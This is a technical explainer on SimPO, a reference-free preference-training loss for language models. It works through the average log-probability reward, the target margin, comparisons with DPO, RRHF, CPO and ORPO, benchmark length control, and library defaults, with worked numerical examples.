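# SimPO and the Average Log-Probability Reward in Preference Training

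## Preference pairs, log-probabilities and direct preference optimization

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses. It scores each response by the average log-probability that the model itself gives to its tokens. SimPO drew attention because Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, reported higher benchmark scores than direct preference optimization (DPO), the popular method it simplifies. It also drew attention because their best model ranked first among models under 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses.

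### The log-probability of a response

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a three-token response with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1.

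A product of several hundred such numbers is too small to handle comfortably, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $|y|$ its number of tokens, $y_i$ the token at position $i$ and $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it. The model is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes the weights that training adjusts. In the three-token example, the natural logarithms are about −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, and they add up to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1.

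A token's probability is at most one, so its log-probability is at most zero, and each added token lowers the sum or, if the model is completely certain of that token, leaves it unchanged. The log-probabilities of ten tokens, each with probability 0.5, sum to −6.9, while those of a hundred such tokens sum to −69. A longer response can still have a higher sum than a different, shorter one. For example, a hundred tokens at probability 0.99 sum to −1.0, which is higher than the −1.2 of a single token at 0.3. But ordinary prose is much less predictable than that, so the raw sum mostly ranks short responses above long ones. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the average log-probability, which is −0.69 for both the ten tokens and the hundred tokens at probability 0.5. SimPO builds its reward on this average.

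### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Developers usually begin preference training after they have trained a model on a huge body of text and applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to imitate example responses. SFT needs good examples, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an expert one. A preference pair records such a judgment as a prompt $x$, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

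To learn from pairs, one needs a rule that connects "this response won" to some number that training can push up or down. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for its quality, and that the probability of one response winning depends on the gap:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

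The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ for this prompt. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 for $y_w$ gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it, a property that DPO depends on.

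Training then minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal. It drops to 0.13 when the winner's reward is higher by 2, and rises to 2.13 when the loser's reward is higher by 2.

### From reinforcement learning to the DPO loss

Before DPO, the standard way to use preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains a separate network, the reward model, with the loss just given. Then it has the policy generate responses and adjusts the policy towards those that the reward model scores highly, subject to a penalty:

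$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and over responses that the policy generates. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's probability, and it is zero when the two models agree everywhere. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is only accurate on responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty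 the policy can collapse to a few high-scoring answers.

RLHF works, but it means training several networks and sampling from the policy throughout. The DPO derivation removes most of that machinery in a few lines of algebra. The penalized objective has a known exact solution, in which the best policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

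$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible response, so the formula is of little direct use. One can, however, turn it around and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and it cancels in the subtraction. What remains contains only the policy and the reference model, and it gives the DPO loss:

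$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average runs over $\mathcal{D}$, the dataset of preference pairs. The implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ is a score computed from the policy's probabilities (and here also the reference model's), without a separate reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens the procedure to supervised learning because it fits a fixed dataset directly.

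Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives the winner a log-probability of −42 and the loser −34. After some training, the policy gives them −40 and −35. The winner's log ratio is +2 and the loser's is −1, so the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, the gap between them is 0.3, and the loss is 0.55. The loss has fallen from 0.69 at the start of training, when the policy and reference model were identical, but the policy still assigns the losing response a far higher probability than the winning one.

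DPO bases a response's reward on how much its log-probability has changed from its value under the reference model. A response that was already improbable under the reference model, perhaps because it is long, is not at a disadvantage for that reason. However, the log ratio is still a sum over tokens, so DPO does not normalize for length.

The reference model also helps keep the trained model close to it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in DPO, because the loss has no term that measures the divergence and restrains the model through $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\beta$ instead. A reward gap of 3, at which the Bradley-Terry probability reaches 0.95, requires the two log ratios to differ by 30 when $\beta$ is 0.1 but only by 6 when $\beta$ is 0.5. With the larger $\beta$, the loss is therefore close to zero after a much smaller change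 in the log ratios.

The gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model's parameters, raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. It gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate. Training needs log-probabilities for every response from both the policy and the reference model. The reference model therefore takes extra memory and computation, which SimPO avoids by not using one.

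### Where the pairs come from

Most of the SimPO experiments use prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built to replace human raters with a model. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, covering things like general chat, instruction following and questions designed to catch false beliefs. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected a response from each. They then gave GPT-4 all four responses at once, and it scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

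Scores must be converted into preference pairs before DPO or SimPO can use them. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) explains that practitioners do this by comparing either an overall score or the average of the four aspect scores. The paper points out that this discards the size of the gap, so a pair scored 5 against 1 gets the same label as a pair scored 3 against 2.

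UltraFeedback's responses come from other models, which may write very differently from the policy. So for models that already had instruction training, Meng and colleagues kept only the prompts. They sampled five new responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a reward model, and took the highest-scoring response as $y_w$ and the lowest as $y_l$. They used two reward models for the scoring.

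PairRM is the smaller, at 0.4 billion parameters. Unlike most reward models, which read one response at a time, it reads the prompt and two candidate responses together and scores each response relative to the other. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) designed the underlying method in *LLM-Blender*, arguing that good responses often differ too subtly for separate scoring to catch. By default, the method compares every pair of candidates in both orders, which takes twenty runs for five responses, and ranks the candidates by their total margins. LLM-Blender's model card for PairRM lists six training datasets, including UltraFeedback, and a maximum of 412 tokens per candidate.

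ArmoRM has 8 billion parameters and scores responses one at a time. It predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and code readability. A small second network then weights the ratings according to the prompt, so that safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a mathematics problem. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity rating from each one, chosen to make its correlation with verbosity zero across UltraFeedback. This should make ArmoRM less likely to favour a response for its length, though a correction that holds on average over one dataset may not hold for samples from a particular policy. Meng and colleagues regarded ArmoRM as the stronger labeller and used it for their Gemma-2 models.

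### How the three benchmarks keep score

The SimPO experiments mainly use three benchmarks of open-ended conversation, in which another language model grades the responses. The table lists the settings Meng and colleagues used.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Judge | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 | Win rate |
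| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | None | Average grade from 1 to 10 |

In AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares the tested model's response with the baseline's and outputs the probability that the tested model's response is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model identical to the baseline would score 50%.

Arena-Hard is designed to test models on harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users and grouped them by topic. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate the prompts for qualities such as specificity and required expertise, then sampled two prompts from each of 250 high-quality topics. The judge writes its own answer before rating the two responses on a five-point scale, once in each order. Win rates on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 are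 not comparable because the two benchmarks use different baseline models.

For MT-Bench, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote ten questions with follow-ups in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. The judge grades each answer by itself, without comparing it to another model's. In the same paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, they found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. This is the main justification for using model judges despite their known biases. Of the three benchmarks, MT-Bench is the worst at telling models apart. When Li and colleagues compared 20 models, MT-Bench gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for only 22.6% of the model pairs, against 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 87.4% for their own Arena-Hard.

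The length-controlled win rate exists because the raw win rate was easy to inflate with longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed only the baseline model's instructions. Its win rate against its normal outputs was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

The length correction uses a regression that models the judge's preference on each prompt as a sigmoid of the sum of three terms. One term is for which model wrote the response, one for the difference in length between the two responses, and one for how hard the prompt is for the baseline. The length term flattens out, so an enormous difference counts for little more than a large one. Setting the length term to zero after fitting and averaging the predicted preferences over all 805 prompts gives an estimate of what the win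 rate would have been if both responses had been equally long.

With this correction, the same change of instructions moved the baseline model's win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected win rate is still somewhat sensitive to length. An older GPT-4 version went from 21.6% when concise to 33.8% when verbose, and in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), length instructions alone moved one Llama-3 8B model between 23% and 29%. Gaps of a few points between models that write at different lengths therefore still warrant some caution.

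## The SimPO loss step by step

SimPO keeps the Bradley-Terry model and the logistic loss but replaces DPO's log ratio with a reward that depends only on the policy. In an example preference pair, the winner has 20 tokens and a summed log-probability of −16, and the loser has 10 tokens and a summed log-probability of −9.

### From the sum to the average

The simplest reward without a reference model is the summed log-probability. On this pair it scores the loser 7 higher, even though the winner's tokens are slightly more probable on average. If the loser stayed at −9, the winner's tokens would have to average −0.45 instead of −0.8 to draw level, which means raising their typical probability from 0.45 to 0.64. Meng and colleagues object to the sum because, whenever the winner is the longer response, training has to inflate the probabilities of long sequences artificially, which makes degenerate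 output more likely. A short winner, on the other hand, may lead on the sum merely because it is short, and then the loss is already close to zero and the model learns little from the pair.

Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives −0.8 for the winner and −0.9 for the loser, so the winner now leads by 0.1. SimPO's reward is this average multiplied by a constant $\beta$:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \beta\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

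The exponential of the average log-probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or the inverse perplexity. It is 0.449 for the winner and 0.407 for the loser.

Length still affects the average. Suppose the winner continued with 20 more tokens of boilerplate, each with probability 0.9. Its sum would fall from −16 to −18.1, but its average would rise from −0.8 to −0.45. A single mistake also lowers the average less in a longer response. A token with probability 0.001 contributes −0.69 to the average of a 10-token response but only −0.02 to that of a 300-token response.

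### Where the average came from

The average log-probability was a standard score in machine translation long before preference training. Translation systems often use beam search, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial translations, extends each by a word, and repeats. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) notes that plain beam search tends to favour short outputs because it ranks candidates by summed log-probability. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) points out that a wider beam makes this worse, because it is better at finding the short sentences that the score wrongly favours. Dividing the sum by the sentence's length means the search looks for the highest average log-probability per word instead.

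Papers differ on who first used length normalization. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) credits a 2014 translation system by Bahdanau and colleagues, and attributes the method's popularity to its lack of hyperparameters. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, cites work from 2013 and 2015, and Meng and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Graves. Google used a softer version that raises the length term to an adjustable exponent $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 0$ means no correction. Together with a penalty for leaving source words untranslated, it raised the system's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 30.3 to 31.4. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* reports that both corrections helped less after the model had been refined with reinforcement learning.

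Researchers use the same average to get language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They compute it for each option and pick the highest, so that longer options aren't at a disadvantage. Meng and colleagues cite the 2020 GPT-3 paper as an example.

In beam search and multiple-choice scoring, the model's weights stay fixed and the average log-probability is used only to choose among candidates. SimPO trains the weights to change the average, so it relies much more heavily on the average as a measure of quality. Meng and colleagues justify this by arguing that the average approximates the quantity that guides generation.

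Length normalization has since appeared in reinforcement learning. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (2025) uses the ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under an older version. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, in the documentation for the training library TRL, the method raises this ratio to the power $1/|y|$, which again gives a geometric mean over tokens.

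### Scale, margin and loss

With $\beta = 2$, the rewards in the example are −1.6 and −1.8, a difference of 0.2. This $\beta$ is much larger than the 0.1 common in DPO, but the two constants multiply different quantities. SimPO multiplies each token's log-probability by $\beta/|y|$, which is 0.1 for the 20-token winner and less than 0.007 for a 300-token response.

The constant $\beta$ also has a different meaning in SimPO than in DPO, where it comes from the strength of the KL penalty. SimPO has no reference model, so its $\beta$ only sets how sharply the loss responds to a difference in average log-probability. No term in the loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues instead rely on a small learning rate, varied training data and the tendency of large models to retain what they know. They concede that, in principle, a model could reach a low loss while its output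 degenerates.

The other new constant is the target reward margin $\gamma$, which SimPO subtracts from the reward difference:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_w) - r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the average log-probabilities of the winner and the loser. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the dataset gives the full loss:

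$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta a_w - \beta a_l - \gamma)\big]$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the number inside the sigmoid is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the loss on the pair is about 1.17. With $\gamma = 0$, the loss would be about 0.60. The policy already ranks this pair correctly, but the reward difference is well short of the margin, so the loss stays high.

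When the winner leads by exactly $\gamma$, the loss is still 0.69, the same as for a tie in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows but never reaches zero, so the margin isn't a cutoff.

Statisticians call a constant like $\gamma$ a home advantage, because the Bradley-Terry model is often used for sports results, where a visiting team has to be better than its host to have an even chance. But both teams know the venue before the match, whereas SimPO always gives the advantage to the response that lost. With equal rewards and $\gamma = 1$, the formula gives each response a 0.27 chance of beating the other, and these chances don't add up to one. So with a margin, $p$ is a training target and no longer an estimate of how often a judge would prefer the response.

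Meng and colleagues motivate the margin by pointing to classifiers such as support vector machines, where a wider gap between two classes tends to improve performance on new data. They note that this pattern applies to models trained from random initial weights. Preference training starts with a model that has already learned a great deal, and the "classes" are two responses to one prompt, so the classifier results are a reason to try a margin but only weak evidence that it will help.

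### Four losses without a reference model

Most of these components predate SimPO. Hongyi Yuan, Zheng Yuan and colleagues used the average log-probability for preference training a year earlier, in *RRHF: Rank Responses to align Human Feedback* (2023). RRHF takes several responses to a prompt, from any source, and scores for them from humans or a reward model. The loss for each pair of responses is zero if the policy's average log-probabilities rank them in the same order as the scores, and otherwise equals the difference between the averages. An SFT term keeps the model imitating a good response. Yuan and colleagues also considered a margin, but dropped it because results were good without one and tuning it took time.

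Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), which Xu and colleagues published in 2024 for machine translation, applies the logistic loss to summed log-probabilities. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which Hong and colleagues published the same year, compares odds, where the odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$.

The table gives Meng and colleagues' versions of the four losses for one pair. $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the summed log-probabilities of the winner and loser, $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the averages, and $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the geometric means $e^{a_w}$ and $e^{a_l}$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between ranking and imitation. The last column applies each ranking term to the example pair, with $\beta = 0.1$ for CPO and $\lambda = 1$ for ORPO.

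| Method | Ranking term | Imitation term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | $\max(0,\; a_l - a_w)$ | $-\lambda S_w$ | 0 |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta S_w - \beta S_l)$ | $-\lambda S_w$ | 1.10 |
| ORPO | $-\lambda\log\sigma\big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\big)$ | $-a_w$ | 0.61 |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta a_w - \beta a_l - \gamma)$ | None | 1.17 |

The values in the last column aren't on a common scale, but they show what each method responds to. RRHF's ranking loss is zero because the winner already has the higher average log-probability. CPO's loss is well above 0.69, the value for a tie, because the loser has the higher summed log-probability. ORPO's loss is slightly below 0.69 because the winner leads narrowly. The winner also leads narrowly under SimPO, but the margin pushes the loss above 0.69.

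ORPO resembles SimPO more closely than its formula suggests. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) broke a range of preference losses into their components and found that ORPO's odds ratio includes length normalization, a connection they say researchers had overlooked. When the winner's average log-probability is only slightly higher than the loser's, ORPO's ranking term is nearly the same as a logistic loss on the averages, with $\beta$ replaced by $1/(1-p_l)$. In the example that factor is 1.69, so on this pair ORPO acts much like SimPO with $\beta = 1.69$ and no margin, plus a term that trains the model to imitate the winner.

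Margins were not new either. SLiC-HF, a 2023 method, requires the winner's summed log-probability to exceed the loser's by a fixed amount, and the DPO variant IPO trains the difference between the two log ratios towards a fixed target. SimPO's contribution is to combine the average log-probability from RRHF, a logistic loss without a reference model as in CPO, and a margin, without adding an imitation term.

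### The gradient

The gradient shows how hard the loss pushes on each token. For one pair, let $u$ be the number inside the sigmoid:

$$u = \beta a_w - \beta a_l - \gamma$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. Multiplying by the gradient of $u$, as the chain rule requires, gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, s\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right], \qquad s = \sigma(-u)$$

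As in DPO, each training step raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. The gradient weight $s$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the pair counts. In the example, $s = \sigma(0.8)$, which is about 0.69. Without the margin it would be about 0.45, so a $\gamma$ of 1 makes this pair count about 50% more.

The weight changes smoothly with the lead. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, it is 0.95 when the winner's average is 1 below the loser's, 0.73 when the averages are equal, 0.5 when the winner leads by 0.5, and 0.27 when it leads by 1. RRHF instead gives every wrongly ranked pair a weight of 1 and every correctly ranked pair 0. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) argues that this weight can be too large and reports that it substantially harmed performance on reasoning tasks.

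A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each token of the winner gets a coefficient of $\beta s/|y_w|$ and each token of the loser gets $-\beta s/|y_l|$. In the example, these are 0.069 and −0.138. The coefficient on each token of the shorter response is twice as large in magnitude, but each response's coefficients add up to the same magnitude, 1.38.

DPO's gradient has no division by length:

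$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, d\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $d$ is the corresponding weight, which DPO computes from the log ratios. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so $d$ is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, every token in the example pair gets a coefficient of magnitude 0.05, and these magnitudes add up to 1.0 for the winner and 0.5 for the loser. Longer responses therefore have more influence on the update. Meng and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that DPO can exploit length. Zhao and colleagues likewise say that length normalization reduces verbosity because of the factor $1/|y|$.

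SimPO's weight $s$ also differs from DPO's $d$ in that it depends only on the policy's current average log-probabilities, not on where the policy started. In the DPO example from the previous section, the policy gave the loser a much higher probability than the winner, yet $d$ would be only 0.43 because the winner had gained on the loser relative to the reference model.

When two responses begin with the same words, each shared token has the same context in both, so the gradient of its log-probability is also the same. In DPO, the upward push from the winner and the downward push from the loser therefore cancel, but in SimPO, which divides by length, they cancel only if the responses are equally long. If the two responses in the example shared an opening, each token in it would have a net coefficient of 0.069 − 0.138 = −0.069, and training would lower the opening's probability. If the winner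 were the shorter response, training would raise it.

These coefficients only partly determine how much a token's probability changes. If the model already predicts a token with near certainty, the gradient of that token's log-probability is small, whatever its coefficient. Meng and colleagues also trained with the Adam optimizer, which rescales gradients, so the relative sizes of the coefficients matter more than their absolute sizes.

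### What gamma divided by beta means

Taking $\beta$ outside the brackets makes the margin easier to interpret:

$$u = \beta\left(a_w - a_l - \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\right)$$

The winner meets the target when its average log-probability exceeds the loser's by at least $\gamma/\beta$. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, this margin is 0.5 per token, so the geometric mean of the winner's token probabilities has to be at least $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times the loser's. In the example it is only 1.11 times as large.

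The policy could meet the target by raising the winner's average from −0.8 to −0.4, which would lift its geometric mean from 0.45 to 0.67. It could also keep the winner at −0.8 and lower the loser from −0.9 to −1.3. Both could also become less probable, with the winner falling to −1.0 and the loser to −1.5. The loss is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the difference between the two averages. None of SimPO's terms guarantees that the winning response becomes more likely, whereas RRHF, CPO and ORPO all have an imitation term that rewards this directly.

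A per-token gap compounds over a whole response. For two 10-token responses, a gap of 0.5 makes the winner $e^5$, or about 150, times as probable as the loser. For two 300-token responses, the factor is $e^{150}$, or about $10^{65}$. In DPO, by contrast, a given difference between the summed log ratios produces the same loss whether the responses have 10 tokens or 300.

Doubling $\beta$ alone therefore halves the required gap and also makes the loss respond more sharply around it. Changing only the sharpness requires scaling $\gamma$ by the same factor as $\beta$. Some training configurations avoid this problem by taking the ratio $\gamma/\beta$ as an input. Nous Research's *Simpo Training*, a guide to running the method, sets $\beta$ to 2.0 and `gamma_beta_ratio` to 0.5, the same values as in the example.

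Zhao and colleagues give the margin another interpretation. Suppose one applies length normalization to DPO, dividing each log ratio by the number of tokens. The number inside the sigmoid becomes

$$\beta\big[(a_w - a_l) - (a_w^{\mathrm{ref}} - a_l^{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

where $a^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the average log-probability under the reference model. Now imagine a reference model that favours the winner by the same amount, $\gamma/\beta$, on every pair. Substituting that amount for the second bracket gives exactly SimPO's loss. On this reading, SimPO does have a reference of a sort: an imaginary model that ranks every training pair correctly, and always by the same distance. A real reference model's lead varies from pair to pair and is often negative, so in length-normalized DPO the required gap varies too.

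### Code and library defaults

The whole loss fits in a few lines of Python-like pseudocode:

```python
def average_logp(model, prompt, response):
    tokens = prompt + response
    logp = log_softmax(model(tokens))
    total, count = 0, 0
    for i in range(1, len(tokens)):
        if i >= len(prompt):               # skip prompt tokens
            total += logp[i - 1][tokens[i]]  # position i-1 predicts token i
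            count += 1
    return total / count

def simpo_loss(model, prompt, winner, loser, beta, gamma):
    gap = (average_logp(model, prompt, winner)
           - average_logp(model, prompt, loser))
    return -log_sigmoid(beta * gap - gamma)
```

The model's input contains both the prompt and the response, but only the response's tokens should enter the average. Code selects them with a mask, an array that marks which positions count. In practice, code processes many pairs in a batch, so the mask also excludes padding, the filler tokens that make all the sequences the same length.

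A masking error does more damage in SimPO than in DPO. If DPO code includes the prompt's log-probability by accident, it cancels in the subtraction because it is the same for both responses. In SimPO it doesn't cancel, because each response's sum is divided by its own length. Suppose the example's prompt has 30 tokens, and the code leaves them out of the sum but counts them in the length. The winner's average becomes −16/50 = −0.32 and the loser's −9/40 = −0.225, so the loser wrongly scores higher.

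Several public libraries include the loss. TRL offers it as an option in its CPO trainer. According to Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer* documentation for version 0.25.0, users select it with `loss_type="simpo"`, set `cpo_alpha` to zero and choose a recommended value for `simpo_gamma`. `cpo_alpha` weights CPO's imitation term, which the original SimPO lacks. A nonzero value gives a hybrid called CPO-SimPO, which Hugging Face describes as more stable. By version 1.4.0, the trainer had moved to TRL's experimental module, according to *CPO Trainer*.

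PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, has a separate function for the SimPO loss. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo* subtracts $\gamma/\beta$ from the difference between the averages and then multiplies by $\beta$, as in the rearranged formula above. The calling code has to supply the averages. If it passed sums instead, as torchtune's DPO loss expects, the function would run without an error, but with the library's defaults $u$ would be −14.5 on the example pair instead of −0.3.

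Averaging the log-probabilities corrects for length but does nothing to keep the policy close to its starting point. The explanation in the code comments, that SimPO uses averages "to eliminate the need for a reference model to regularize the policy", is therefore misleading.

Swift's *RLHF*, another library's guide to preference training, documents the loss with an imitation term switched on by default, and tells users to set its weight to zero for the original algorithm. Twinkle, a further library, gives an example call with only $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The documented values differ a good deal:

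| Library | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Required gap $\gamma/\beta$ | Weight of imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 0.25.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| torchtune | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | None |
| Swift | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Twinkle (example call) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | None |

TRL's trainer shares a single $\beta$ among several losses, and its default of 0.1 suits those that use summed log-probabilities. Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, but TRL's SimPO instructions don't include changing the default. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the winner's geometric-mean token probability would have to be about 148 times the loser's to meet the target. The gradient weight would also barely distinguish good rankings from bad ones, at 0.65 when the winner's average log-probability is lower by 1 and 0.60 when it is higher by 1. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the corresponding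 weights are 0.95 and 0.27.

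## What theory supports in the average log-probability reward

Meng and colleagues justify the average log-probability reward mainly by arguing that training should reward the quantity that guides generation. DPO's reward includes the reference model, which plays no part in generation. A policy can therefore rank a pair correctly under DPO's reward and still give the losing response the higher probability, as in the DPO example from the first section.

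### How often DPO's reward and the policy disagree

To measure the mismatch, Meng and colleagues ranked the two responses in each UltraFeedback training pair by DPO's reward and by the policy's average log-probability after DPO training. Among the pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, almost half had a higher average log-probability for the rejected response. In SimPO the two rankings are always the same, because the reward is the average log-probability multiplied by a positive constant.

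Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found the same pattern in models released by other developers. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the winner the higher probability. Four models trained with DPO or RLHF scored 53% to 54% by average log-probability and 40% to 42% by summed log-probability. Chance is 50%.

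Some of this mismatch is built into DPO. Chen and colleagues derive the probabilities that perfect DPO training would produce, where $q$ is the share of raters who prefer the winner:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the DPO example, the reference model makes the loser $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as probable as the winner. If 60% of raters prefer the winner and $\beta$ is 0.1, the second factor is about 58, so the ideal policy would still make the loser about 50 times as probable. The winner would become more probable than the loser only if more than 69% of raters preferred it. The KL penalty is intended to work this way, so that preferences shift the reference model's probabilities without overriding them.

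However, the penalty doesn't explain most of the shortfall, because real DPO training stops well short of the optimum. For the same four models, Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would give a ranking accuracy of 73% to 99%, taking the median over a range of $\beta$ values.

### Sampling follows the sum

Language models usually generate text by sampling each token in proportion to its probability, so the chance of producing a particular response depends on its summed log-probability. Generation rarely involves a search for the highest average log-probability. Later papers have nevertheless repeated the claim that SimPO's reward matches generation. *AlphaPO* (2025), for example, credits SimPO with "ensuring reward maximization aligns with inference".

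In the SimPO example, the winner has a higher average log-probability than the loser (−0.8 against −0.9) but a lower sum (−16 against −9), so the model would sample the loser about 1,100 times as often. Training can reach SimPO's target margin without reversing this. If the averages moved to −1.0 and −1.5, the winner would lead by the required 0.5 per token, but the sums would be −20 and −15, and the model would still sample the loser about 150 times as often.

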